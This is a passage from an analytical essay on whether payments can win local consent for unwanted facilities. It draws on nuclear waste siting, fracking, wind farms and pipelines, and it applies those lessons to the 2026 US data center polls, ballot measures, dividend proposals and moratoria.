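The preference makes sense if accepting money feels shameful. A resident who votes for a landfill because the town will get a new school can say, perhaps truthfully, that she did it for the children. Everyone can also use a public building, so residents don't have to argue about who lost the most. This fits O'Hare's advice to compensate communities indirectly and counts against Thompson's annual checks. But residents who don't trust their council to build the school may still prefer the check.

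Sweden went furthest in separating payment from harm. The municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn both wanted to host the country's repository for spent nuclear fuel. Before the waste company SKB chose between them in 2009, it and its owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two places, with about three-quarters going to whichever one lost. Östhammar won the repository and got the smaller share, so it was hard to describe the money as payment for accepting danger.

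### The Massachusetts law

A 1980 Massachusetts law came close to putting the economists' theory into practice. A company that wanted to build a hazardous waste plant had to negotiate with a committee from the host town and sign an agreement that covered compensation. The state helped pay for the town's technical advice. If the two sides couldn't agree, the dispute went to binding arbitration, and the town couldn't rezone the land to keep the plant out.

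Companies made a handful of proposals over the following decade, and every one failed. Residents mostly didn't want to discuss terms, because that meant accepting that the plant would come, so they fought the proposals politically. They could get compensation under the law but had no clear right to refuse the plant, so the offer may have looked more like consolation than payment for their consent.

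Compulsory arbitration can't be the whole explanation. Wisconsin passed a similar law for landfills at about the same time, which also backed negotiations with arbitration, and many towns signed agreements with landfill operators. People knew what a landfill was, and their own trash had to go somewhere. The Massachusetts plants were unfamiliar and would have treated chemicals from other places. Many residents see a data center as more like those plants than like a landfill.

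### Towns that competed for nuclear waste

South Korea spent almost two decades failing to find a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. In 2003 the head of Buan county volunteered the island of Wido over the objections of the county council. Some islanders had expected direct cash payments, which the government then ruled out. Months of violent protest followed, and in February 2004 about 92% of voters in an unofficial referendum rejected the site.

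The government then changed the rules. It promised by law that the host would never have to take the more dangerous spent fuel, and fixed the main subsidy at 300 billion won, then about $300 million. The host would also get the headquarters of the state nuclear company and a fee for the waste it received. Any place that applied had to hold a binding vote, and the place with the highest share of votes in favor would win.

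Four places voted on hosting the repository on November 2, 2005. Gyeongju won with 89.5% in favor, ahead of Gunsan with 84.4%, Yeongdeok with 79.3% and Pohang with 67.5%. The repository began burying waste in 2015. Gyeongju had about 270,000 residents, so the main subsidy, a one-time payment to the city, came to roughly $1,100 per resident. People in the Swiss survey had turned down several times that amount per year.

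The vote was an imperfect measure of consent. Local officials campaigned hard for a yes, and opponents accused them of collecting absentee ballots improperly. Regional rivalry also helped the yes vote, since Gunsan and Gyeongju each wanted to beat the other. The rules were designed partly to produce that rivalry, because competition between cities makes a subsidy look like a prize, whereas in Buan the same subsidy had looked like a bribe.

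Finland and Sweden relied more on the right to refuse than on money. Finnish law gives a municipality a veto over any nuclear facility. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept the country's spent fuel. The waste company Posiva had agreed to rent and restore an old manor house there and to lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. In Sweden, the waste company SKB first looked for volunteers in the north, but residents voted against further studies in Storuman in 1995 and in Malå in 1997. SKB left both places and settled on Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both had reactors. Östhammar's council gave its final approval by 38 votes to 11 in 2020.

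### What differed

| Place | Could the host refuse? | Did other places compete? | Reactors already there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1980s | Not clearly | No | No | Nothing built |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state could object, but Congress overrode it | No, after 1987 | No | Not built |
| Wolfenschiessen | Yes, and so could the canton | No open contest | No | Village accepted, canton refused |
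| Buan, 2003 | No binding vote | No | No | Abandoned |
| Gyeongju, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built |
| Eurajoki, 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Built |
| Östhammar, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved |

Every host that got a repository could have refused it and already had reactors, so the table alone can't show whether the right to refuse or the reactors mattered more. Reactors bring jobs, and people who have worked at a plant for thirty years tend to trust the company that runs it. They may also reason that the waste is already in town. But large majorities also voted yes in the Korean runners-up, Gunsan, Yeongdeok and Pohang, which had no reactors. Existing nuclear jobs evidently weren't necessary once the vote was binding, the money was guaranteed and other places wanted the repository.

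Data center developers also make towns compete, but in secret and without promising to accept a refusal. They could copy the Korean rules fairly easily by publishing an offer, inviting applications and promising to stay away from any place that votes no. They would lose some sites, as SKB did in Storuman and Malå. But each of these countries needed only one willing host, and developers of frontier training campuses don't need many more if Masley is right that such training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses.

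An AI company that wants to train its next model in 2027 can't wait nearly as long for a site as nuclear waste programs have. Sweden's search took almost thirty years and Finland's took nearly two decades. The Korean contest took only months once the government had announced it, but it came after almost twenty years of failure. Waste can stay in a cooling pool while a town decides.

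## Studies of fracking, wind farms and pipelines

Gas drillers, wind companies and pipeline builders need land in many places and lose money while they wait, so a data center developer's dealings with opponents are more like theirs than like a nuclear waste agency's. They have paid groups ranging from the owners of a single field to whole regions.

### Royalties and fees in Pennsylvania

Fracking releases natural gas by pumping fluid into shale until the rock cracks. In Pennsylvania, whoever owns the gas under a property can lease it to a drilling company for a signing bonus and a royalty of at least one-eighth. Many people own a house but not the gas beneath it, because an earlier owner sold the mineral rights separately. They live with the same trucks and noise as neighbors who leased their gas, but receive no bonus or royalty.

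In 2012 Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 13, which charges drillers a yearly fee for each well. The fee has raised roughly $150 million to $280 million a year, and about half goes to the counties and municipalities where companies drill. The same law stopped municipalities from using zoning to keep wells out of residential areas. Several towns sued, so they evidently didn't regard the money as a substitute for the power to decide where wells could go. In December 2013 the state's Supreme Court struck down the limits on zoning and left the fee in place.

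Pennsylvania voters were still divided over fracking after eight years of fees, with 48% in favor and 52% against in a CBS News poll in August 2020. But drilling continued, and the state never came close to a statewide ban. New York, which sits on part of the same shale, announced a ban in December 2014, before companies had drilled there on a large scale. Few New Yorkers were collecting royalties that a ban would have ended, whereas many Pennsylvania landowners and local governments already depended on gas money. Payments may have protected the industry mainly by giving its supporters something to lose. The two states have different politics, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

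In *The local economic and welfare consequences of hydraulic fracturing*, Bartik, Currie and colleagues estimated whether fracking left host communities better off. They compared places over the shale best suited to drilling with places over less suitable shale, before and after fracking began. They used incomes and house prices to infer what residents thought of the change. If house prices rise by less than the income gains would justify, people probably dislike something else about living there. They estimated that the average household gained about $2,500 a year overall. An earlier version (Bartik, Currie and colleagues, 2016) valued the damage from noise, crime and similar changes at $1,000 to $1,600 per household a year, less than the economic gains.

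Many neighbors can be angry even when residents gain on average. A family with a good lease can gain many times the average, while a renter may get the noise and a higher rent. This problem is worse for data centers than for gas wells, because data centers pay no royalties to the farms around them and employ few people once construction ends.

### Britain's shale wealth fund

The British state owns the oil and gas underground, so landowners there receive no royalties, and the government had to create a payment instead. HM Treasury's *Shale Wealth Fund* (2016) proposed setting aside up to 10% of tax revenue from shale gas, capped at £10 million per community over about 25 years. Residents might receive some of it directly. The document gave no figure per household but said the amount might be "relatively small".

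The widely repeated figure of £10,000 a household came from newspapers, some of which suggested £13,000 or £20,000, according to Drill or Drop's *Local people have first call on shale wealth fund says government* (2016). MailOnline got £13,605 by dividing the whole £10 million fund among the 735 households of Balcombe, a village known for its protests against drilling. That would be £544 a year over 25 years, paid only if a well made enough taxable profit to fill the fund.

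The Independent's *Theresa May accused of trying to bribe public to accept fracking* reported that opponents called the plan a bribe. The Conversation's *Government will need to do more than share shale gas profits* cited a poll commissioned by Friends of the Earth, which campaigns against fracking. In that poll, 33% of people said they would support fracking if households were paid, 43% said they would oppose it regardless, and about a quarter were undecided.

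The fund never paid anyone, because no British shale well reached commercial production. A separate industry scheme, which promised £100,000 for each site where a company fracked, did pay residents near Preston New Road in Lancashire. The county council refused to let the company Cuadrilla drill there in 2015, but the national government overruled it in 2016. In 2018, 29 households within a kilometer of the site got £2,070 each, and 259 households slightly farther away got £150 each. The payments came after residents had lost, and protests at the gates continued.

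Drilling stopped in 2019 because fracking at Preston New Road set off a magnitude 2.9 earthquake in August, and the government imposed a moratorium in England that November. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022 while promising to require local consent, and her successor restored it a month later. The British case therefore shows how people responded to a distant, uncertain promise and some small checks, but nobody tested how they would respond to £10,000 in cash. A data center's tax payments are easier to predict than the profits of an undrilled well, so a promise based on them should be more believable.

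### Paying landowners and paying neighbors

A wind developer leases small pieces of farmland for its turbines and pays the owners every year for decades. Neighbors see and hear the same turbines but often receive no payment.

Huron County, Michigan, had more wind turbines than any other county in the state when it voted on two new projects in May 2017. Supporters pointed to jobs and millions of dollars in tax revenue, according to Michigan Public's *DTE will refocus future wind energy plans after Huron County voters reject* (2017). The utility DTE had already signed leases for up to 70 turbines. About 63% of voters opposed each project, rejecting DTE's by 1,923 to 1,110 and NextEra's by 1,934 to 1,120, according to ThumbWind's *Michigan Thumb Reject Wind Projects* (2017). DTE said it would look outside the county for future wind projects.

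Mills (2017), who studies wind energy at the University of Michigan, put the county government's wind revenue at $2.749 million in 2015, or less than $100 per resident. Her explanations for the vote include worry about changes to the state's tax tables for turbines, which made the promised revenue look less secure. Residents also told her they had already done their part, but she doubted that this was the root cause. Support ranged from 26% to 54% across the county's voting areas.

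Mills concluded that wind developers who pay more landowners directly "help keep the peace". She noticed more of them paying owners who had no turbine on their land and said this reduced tension between neighbors, according to Canary Media's *University compiles lessons learned after nine years of wind development in Michigan*. She acknowledged that some people would call this buying support.

The largest American survey gives her view some support. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, by Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, reports on 1,705 people who lived within eight kilometers of a turbine in 2016. About 57% felt positive about their local wind project, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative, although developers had paid just 2.5% of them. The researchers then compared the attitudes of paid and unpaid residents on a five-point scale, controlling for progressively more of the other differences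 between them.

| Compared with unpaid neighbors | Adjusting for distance, noise, age and similar facts | Also adjusting for how fair planning seemed | Also adjusting for views on wind, landscape and property values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a turbine | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.09, not significant |
| Paid, but hosts no turbine | +0.53 | +0.20 | +0.07, not significant |

The estimates in the first column are probably too high, because people who already liked turbines were more willing to sign leases. Those in the last column may be too low, because they adjust for people's opinion of the view. If yearly payments improve that opinion, the adjustment removes part of the payments' effect. The real effect could lie anywhere between the two, but the estimates are higher for hosts than for other paid neighbors in every column.

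In the same survey, perceived fairness mattered more than payment. With the middle column's adjustments, residents who thought the planning process was very fair scored 1.15 points higher than those who thought it somewhat fair or had never heard of it, about twice the gap between hosts and unpaid neighbors. People who like a project may also remember its planning more favorably. Other researchers surveyed 520 Michigan residents twice after a nearby wind project opened. Those who thought the process had been fair tended to see more benefit and less harm than those who thought it unfair, and having a financial stake mattered less than perceived fairness.

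Data center developers have more trouble than wind companies in creating a group of contented landowners. They usually buy a site, so a farmer takes one large payment and may move away. A farmer who leases land to a wind company stays in the township, gets paid every year and can vote there. To create a similar group, a data center developer would have to make long-term payments to people whose land it doesn't use, as wind companies have begun to do.

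### Where developers choose to pay

Surveys of wind farm neighbors can't show the effect of payment at a contested site, because developers decide where to offer it. Suppose a developer works in ten calm towns and ten hostile ones. Without payment, nine of the calm towns and three of the hostile ones would approve. The developer pays only in the hostile towns, and five of them approve, two more than would have without payment. But a researcher who compares the groups will find that 50% of the paid towns approved, against 90% of the unpaid ones, and may conclude that payment reduces support.

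A researcher can just as easily make the opposite error by studying only finished projects. That sample would include the five paid towns that said yes but leave out the five that took offense or wanted more.

Wind developers may be more likely to offer community benefits where they expect opposition. Kreider, Brush and colleagues (2025), in *Winds of fortune?*, found voluntary benefits at just under a third of the 1,047 large land-based wind projects in the United States, not counting ordinary taxes and lease payments. Benefits were more common at newer and larger projects, and in communities that were whiter and more Republican, traits that other research has linked to stronger opposition. Kreider and colleagues call this interpretation speculative and note that communities powerful enough to block a project are missing from their data.

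The largest wind projects were less likely to offer benefits, possibly because few people live near them. The counties hosting the 30 biggest had about 7 residents per square kilometer, compared with 27 for all projects. A developer can avoid paying anyone by building where few people live, and data center developers can do much the same wherever there is power.

### Offers in surveys and experiments

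Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding who hears an offer. One group described an imaginary offshore wind farm to 311 people in Exmouth, a town on England's south coast. Support was highest among those who read about payments to the community, and lower among those who also read the criticism that the payments were a kind of bribe. Developers can seldom stop opponents from making that criticism, so the lower level of support is probably more realistic.

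Walker, Russel and Kurz, in *Community benefits or community bribes?*, tested a possible remedy by telling some people that government policy required the payments and others that the developer had chosen to make them. The first group supported the wind farm more, perhaps because a company making required payments doesn't appear to be bribing anyone.

Payment seems to work best on people with no strong opinion. Knauf (2022), in *Can't buy me acceptance?*, had 811 Germans choose between hypothetical wind projects near their homes, with different combinations of cheaper electricity, payments to the municipality and money for social causes. All of these appealed to supporters and to the large group with weak preferences, but had little effect on the small group of opponents. Such payments could help a developer win a majority where most people are indifferent, but most Americans already oppose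 having a data center nearby.

Clean Energy Wire's *Lower local electricity prices could increase acceptance of onshore wind power expansion* describes a German survey in which just over 50% of respondents supported turbines near their homes, rising to 68% if their electricity became significantly cheaper. Respondents didn't have to consider how large a discount a wind farm could afford.

Lindvall, Elwing and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result when they surveyed 8,654 people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States for *Wind energy acceptability across five major economies*. They asked respondents how much they supported building more turbines in their region, then asked again with some of the revenue going to people who live near the turbines. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support fell from 3.82 to 3.67. Support rose by 0.68 points among strong opponents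 but fell by 0.57 among strong supporters. Among Americans, 25% were against the turbines both with and without the payments.

Some of the movement must be an artifact of the scale, because people who answer 1 can only move up and people who answer 5 can only move down. Lindvall and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation because support fell most among the strongest supporters, but random changes of mind would produce the same pattern. The drop in the overall average is harder to explain this way. It may partly reflect who answered, since most respondents would have had no reason to expect to receive a check.

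### Laws that require payment

A law that requires every developer to pay keeps offers from depending on how hostile a town is. Denmark has had such a law for wind developers since 2009. Developers had to compensate homeowners for property value lost because of a turbine and offer local residents at least 20% of the shares in each project. Such co-investment requires people to risk their own money, as Knauf and Wüstenhagen (2023) point out, so it does little for neighbors without savings. In 2020 Denmark replaced the share offer with yearly payments to nearby households and gave owners of the closest homes an option to sell to the developer, much like the guarantee Mowshowitz proposes for data centers.

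The Danish Energy Agency found no clear link between these schemes and local support, according to Global Wind Day's *Local benefit laws per country*, a wind industry document. The industry has an interest in that conclusion because it opposes a Europe-wide requirement for such schemes. Still, the schemes have run long enough that a large effect would be hard to miss.

British wind developers commonly promise communities £5,000 a year for each megawatt they build. Community funds from onshore wind come to about £75 million a year, according to RenewableUK's *Community benefits and engagement onshore wind factsheet* (2025). At £5,000 per megawatt, the 1.6-gigawatt data center planned for DeForest would have owed £8 million a year, or about £700 per resident, which is far less than the $10,000 Thompson suggests.

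These payments aren't supposed to influence planning decisions. One English council approved a single wind turbine partly because the developer promised 4% of its turnover to a community fund. A resident challenged the decision, and in 2019 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the permission was invalid because the donation had nothing to do with the use of the land. For related reasons, *Acceptance, acceptability and environmental justice* questions whether community benefits speed up planning consent. An American town may have more legal freedom to approve a data center in return for a swimming pool, but opponents can still use the deal against the town.

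Community funds also failed to protect onshore wind from national politics. In 2015 the government required new turbines in England to have the local community's backing, which in practice let a fairly small number of objectors block them. Construction nearly stopped until a new government withdrew the rule in 2024.

### Two Canadian pipelines

The energy company Enbridge wanted to build the Northern Gateway pipeline to carry crude oil from Alberta to a tanker port at Kitimat, on the coast of British Columbia. The route crossed the territories of many First Nations, Indigenous peoples with their own governments. Enbridge offered them part ownership, at first 10% and later a third, and eventually signed up 31 First Nations and Métis communities. Kitimat stood to gain jobs from the port, but 58% of its voters voted against the project in a nonbinding vote in April 2014.

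The federal government approved the pipeline two months later. Several First Nations that had not taken the offer went to court, and in 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval because the government hadn't consulted them properly. A new federal government then rejected the project. Enbridge had won over most of the communities it approached, but those communities couldn't waive the rights of the others.

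TC Energy signed deals with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route of its Coastal GasLink pipeline, which carries natural gas to Kitimat. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, whose authority comes from the nation's own law rather than elections, said the councils couldn't consent to a pipeline across the nation's traditional territory. The chiefs' supporters blocked an access road, and in early 2020 protesters elsewhere in Canada blocked railways for weeks. The company got a court injunction, police arrested people at the protest camps, and workers finished the pipeline in 2023. Its cost had risen from C$6.2 billion to about C$14.5 billion, partly because of bad weather, the pandemic and disputes with contractors.

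Opposition continued after both sets of agreements. Northern Gateway's opponents had a complaint that a court would act on, while Coastal GasLink's opponents could delay the work but couldn't get a court to stop it. A pipeline is easier to obstruct than a data center because it needs an unbroken route across hundreds of properties. The new power lines that some data centers require can be obstructed in the same way.

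### What opponents did after payment

| Case | Payment | Timing | Opposition afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania gas | Signing bonuses and royalties to owners of gas rights, well fees to local governments | Bonuses before drilling, royalties once gas flowed, fees after drilling was widespread | Voters split almost evenly in 2020 | Drilling continued |
| English shale gas | Promised community fund, small checks near one site | Checks came after ministers overruled the council | Protests continued | Moratorium in 2019 |
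| Huron County wind | Leases to landowners, taxes to the county | Before the vote | About 63% voted no | Both projects rejected |
| Danish wind | Company shares, lost property value, later yearly payments | Required by law | No clear change | Turbines built, with local disputes |
| Northern Gateway | Part ownership for 31 Indigenous communities | Before approval | Other First Nations sued | Approval quashed in 2016 |
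| Coastal GasLink | Agreements with 20 elected councils | Before construction | Blockades by supporters of hereditary chiefs | Pipeline finished in 2023 |

In Huron County and British Columbia, most of the people who stopped the projects had no deal with the developer. Paying them too might have helped, but the developers would first have had to identify them, and in Huron County that meant anyone who could vote.

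The longest-lasting halts came from governments with authority over many sites. New York's fracking ban has lasted more than eleven years, and the English rule on turbines lasted nine. New York could buy gas from elsewhere and England could build wind farms at sea, so each gave up relatively little by stopping one kind of project. An American state that stops data centers is in a similar position, because its residents can use AI models that run in another state. The federal government would give up much more by stopping data centers nationwide.

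## Polls, ballots and moratoria on data centers

Wind farms and pipelines give only indirect evidence about data centers, but in October 2026 the energy news site Heatmap asked Americans how much money they would want to live near a data center. Its *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports the answers of 2,500 registered voters.

### A price for living near a data center

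Heatmap asked what one-time cash payment, if any, people would accept in exchange for a data center near them. A majority said no amount was enough. Among those who would accept a payment, the median amount was about $10,000 and the mean was $146,000.

The mean is so much higher because the survey accepted any figure up to $999,999, and some people entered that maximum. At most about 15% of those who named a price can have done so, since a larger share would have pushed the mean above $146,000 even if everyone else had asked for nothing. Many of the people who entered the maximum probably meant that they would refuse any offer.

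Heatmap's $10,000 median covers only the people who would accept a payment. The typical voter wouldn't, so on these figures a developer couldn't win over a majority of voters at any price. The University of Virginia's median was also $10,000, but it included the people who wanted more than $1 million.

The wording may explain part of this gap. Heatmap listed refusal as an answer, and respondents lose nothing by refusing hypothetical money. Wolfenschiessen also voted yes after a survey had suggested it would vote no, but about half of the people surveyed there had been willing to host the waste without payment. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a UMass Amherst poll in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their community, so developers are starting with much less support.

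A yearly payment would win over more people than a single one. Ben Thompson suggested $10,000 a year, which, paid indefinitely, is worth about $200,000 today at 5% interest. That would satisfy most people who named a price in Heatmap's poll, but not the majority of respondents, who refused to name one.

Opinion also seems to have moved quickly. When Heatmap asked voters in late summer 2025 whether they would support a data center nearby, 44% said yes and 42% said no. The UMass Amherst poll asked specifically about AI, which probably explains some of the difference between Heatmap's 44% and its 11%. Still, a developer who bases an offer on last year's polls could be badly wrong.

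None of these figures measures how much an offer changes people's minds. To measure that, a pollster would have to describe the same data center to two random groups and mention lower bills, tax revenue or jobs to only one of them. The German survey on wind turbines and cheaper electricity came closer. Heatmap mentioned money to everybody, so its poll can't separate people who would have refused anyway from people who were offended by the offer, as some residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, were when a developer proposed to pay them $10,000 each.

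### The data center dividend

Heatmap asked about cash because the idea had recently entered national politics. In September 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, estimated that a rural county could use the surplus tax revenue from a single AI data center to pay every household $4,500 to $8,900 a year without raising taxes (*Surplus Tax Revenue from a Single Data Center Could Pay Every Household*, 2026). Sam Lyman of the institute promoted the plan in a Heatmap interview, *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026).

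President Trump soon took up the idea in speeches. On October 21 he wrote on Truth Social that companies wanting popular data centers should "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'". As in Thompson's version, the company would pay. In the institute's version, the county pays from tax revenue it could otherwise spend on schools or use to lower other taxes, and the developer pays only its ordinary taxes.

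The institute's figures depend on few households sharing the money. Applied Digital, a data center developer, will pay more than $25 million a year in North Dakota property tax by 2028 or 2029, according to a projection in News From The States. That would be enough to give $4,500 to about 5,600 households. Divided among the 136,000 residents of Fargo, the state's largest city, it would come to $184 each. A tax dividend could be generous in a thinly populated county, but it would give little to each resident of a metropolitan area and nothing to ratepayers in other counties.

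The dividend is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents from the state's oil and mineral royalties. Alaska sent out its first checks in 1982, five years after oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline. The checks may explain why Alaskans still support an existing industry, much as royalties did in Pennsylvania, but they are weaker evidence that payments can persuade people to accept a new one.

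Heatmap concludes that Trump's dividend appears to have backfired, citing the Republican losses in the November midterms. I don't think the elections can show that. Trump posted thirteen days before the vote, too late for any county to set up a dividend before it, and voters had many other reasons to reject his party. Heatmap's poll doesn't show a backlash against his endorsement either, because it was conducted in early to mid October, before the post. It does show that most voters were already unwilling to take a one-time payment.

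### The November 2026 ballots

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. They chose the side that restricted or opposed data centers in 40 of them, according to a Ballotpedia analysis that Greenwood (2026) describes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Other counts differ slightly. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of 45 from the polling firm Redbud Consulting, and Ruddock's figure of thirteen states may include votes from earlier in the year. The counts also depend on which votes qualify; Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes advisory questions and votes on zoning and agreements with developers. In every count, Harwood, North Dakota, was the only town that voted in favor of data centers.

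The measures varied a lot in how firmly they would stop construction.

| Kind of measure | Examples that passed | How building could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Five, in California, Florida and Ohio | Repeal, or a successful challenge in court |
| Partial ban | Twelve, in Kansas, Maine and Ohio | Repeal, or a project small enough to be legal |
| Temporary moratorium | Three in Maine, each for six months | The moratorium runs out |
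| Voter approval for large projects | Thresholds for land, electricity or water | The developer wins a local vote |
| Advisory question | Two in Illinois that expressed opposition | Officials can ignore the result |

Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit allows an ordinary data center but rules out any site for frontier training, because 25 megawatts can power fewer than 250 racks of the AI chips described earlier.

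Several of the Ohio measures amended city charters, which only another public vote can change. A developer who once needed four votes on a council of seven now needs a majority of the city's voters, and Heatmap's poll suggests that payment is least likely to work when voters decide. The bans end at the city limits, though, and a neighboring township may still be willing to negotiate.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters across the ballot measures voted against data centers. The figure doesn't estimate how Americans in general would vote, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are organized. More than half began as citizen initiatives, which people don't start in towns where they like the local data center or don't think about it. One campaign, Conserve Ohio, supported charter amendments in ten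 cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock).

A statewide poll gives some idea of how much this selection matters. In October, Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell). This is close enough to 77% to suggest that the measures passed mainly because data centers are unpopular, and would have passed in many other Ohio towns too. But some people who want a temporary ban would vote against a permanent one. A bigger problem is that some of the towns acted before any developer had made them an offer, after watching what happened to their neighbors, so their voters were not turning one down. The result is strong evidence that voters are hostile to data centers, but rather weak evidence about whether money can reduce that hostility.

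### What Harwood had been offered

Harwood, a town of about 900 people ten miles north of Fargo, voted on the measure when Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion, 280-megawatt data center there. The measure lost 325 to 105, so concessions appear to have worked in Harwood.

The company expected to create about 200 permanent jobs and had agreed to pay for the power equipment it needed, according to ENR's *Construction of $3B Data Center in North Dakota Spurs Annexation Battle*. A substation and a high-voltage line alone will cost it $75 million, and a local power cooperative will own them (Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026)). The mayor, Blake Hankey, told residents that the cooling system would recirculate its water, that concrete buildings would enclose the noisy equipment, and that the head of the electric cooperative had ruled out higher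 rates. None of this paid residents directly, but it addressed most of the compensable grievances that neighbors raise.

Applied Digital also said it wasn't asking the city or state for tax incentives (Jurgens, *Residents attend meeting in Harwood on plans for AI center*). That may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because data center owners in the state had received tens of millions of dollars in sales tax breaks in two years (Dura, 2026, *Data centers in North Dakota have received millions in sales tax breaks*).

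Fargo's interest in the project gave Harwood another reason to value it. In August 2025 Fargo tried to annex about 800 acres that included the site, and Hankey accused it of trying to "steal this project" for its tax revenue. Rivalry between cities helped the yes vote in South Korea's contest to host nuclear waste, and it may have helped here too by giving the town a reason to defend an outsider's project.

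But the measure would have applied only to future projects, not to the two buildings that Applied Digital was putting up. It would have required independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Hankey said the requirements would cost too much for a city of that size and could burden other businesses (Greenwood). A voter who disliked data centers could reasonably have agreed with him and voted no.

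The campaign was also lopsided. The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and the chamber and some residents paid for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said the city's ballot summary made it sound so burdensome that he would have voted no if he had read nothing else, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

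Residents never got to vote on the original deal. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements in July 2025, the company announced the project in August, and the council approved it in September. When the planning committee voted for it unanimously, several people in the audience shouted "shame" (Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025)). Hankey said most of the opponents came from outside Harwood. That may be true, but a vote fourteen months later on a different question can't show whether he was right. At most, Harwood shows that a town can live with a data center, and with what the developer paid for, without a majority voting to restrict the next one.

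### Bills, taxes and a say in the decision

Candidates and organizers talked about money grievances more than any others in 2026. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time (Mahoney). In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the state utility commission in 2025 after a campaign about electricity bills. They won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

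Tax breaks also fed opposition in Texas. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The exemption could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing their schools and giving billions to data centers. This grievance is partly about money and partly about respect, so even if developers paid the tax, those voters might still resent the politicians who had exempted them.

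AI itself is a less common complaint. In Gallup's poll, at most a quarter of opponents mentioned it in their own words. More people ticked it on Verasight's checklist, but that poll also included people who don't oppose data centers. AI is probably the first complaint of a minority and a lesser worry for many more.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Whalen). This seems to show a larger role for AI, but the question combined AI with data centers. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of advanced AI would have given the same answer, and a developer could hope to satisfy only the first voter.

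Some people want a say in data center projects. Amanda Swartz, who is married to Michael Swartz, told Rogelberg that "people deserve a say in projects of this scope". Mahoney traces the same demand to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. He argues that such activists have wanted both protection from pollution and a say in whether companies build polluting facilities in their communities. Cleaner turbines would meet only part of what they want.

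These groups can work together because a ban satisfies all of them. It protects ratepayers' bills and neighbors' quiet, and it gives people who resent the secrecy a clear victory, whereas concessions have to address each complaint separately. Demanding a ban therefore helps the opposition as long as its members don't have to say which complaint matters most. If a state offered real protection on bills in exchange for allowing construction, some members would probably want to take the deal and others would not.

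Officials interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists described a shift from specific complaints to blanket opposition, which suggests that such a split may be getting less likely. One local government employee described "an entire population that hates it" and spent most of the working day trying to establish a common set of facts. The same employee considered the national movement largely misinformed or uninformed. The interviews are useful because the officials had heard the complaints change over time, whereas most polls asked people once. But they are clearly biased, since an official who has heard the same objections at many meetings may stop noticing the differences between them, and may find it convenient to think that opponents can't be satisfied.

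People who oppose all data centers also don't necessarily oppose AI, and better information might still change some of their minds. But the industry's efforts to persuade voters haven't gone well so far. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on the midterms and achieved little.

### How moratoria end

Most candidates who ran against data centers didn't promise to ban them permanently. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, also called for statewide pauses (Ruddock). New York and Texas already have partial freezes.

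The number of local moratoria had passed 100 by March 2026 and has surely risen since. That figure counts decisions to start a moratorium but doesn't show how many councils later let one lapse, extended it, or replaced it with rules that allowed building to resume. Those outcomes matter much more to whether moratoria slow construction in the long term. Many last only six months or a year, so a town can appear in the count long after developers have returned.

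Governments often use a moratorium to write rules. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the increase in moratoria to local governments that can't keep up with applications and want time to develop a policy. It reviewed 42 local ordinances and 12 state actions on data centers, so many governments have already turned to regulation. DeKalb County, near Atlanta, paused new data centers in summer 2025 and extended the pause into 2026 while it worked on its zoning rules. An extension like that can result from hardened opposition or just from slow planning.

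Some foreign moratoria have lasted long enough to show what can follow.

| Place | Pause began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | 2019 | New data centers allowed from 2020 in chosen areas, with limits on power |
| Singapore | 2019 | Lifted in 2022, with about 80 megawatts awarded to four operators in 2023 |
| Dublin area | About 2021 | New national rules in December 2025, requiring large sites to provide their own power generation or storage |

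All three places allowed construction again, but on terms set by their governments. The new capacity in Singapore's first round after the pause was small enough to fit inside one building of a modern AI campus. A moratorium can therefore keep limiting growth after it ends, if the rules that replace it are tight. But these pauses came mostly from officials worried about land and electricity, not from angry voters. Such officials can declare the problem solved once the grid has room. An American governor who won an election by attacking data centers may find it harder to allow new ones.

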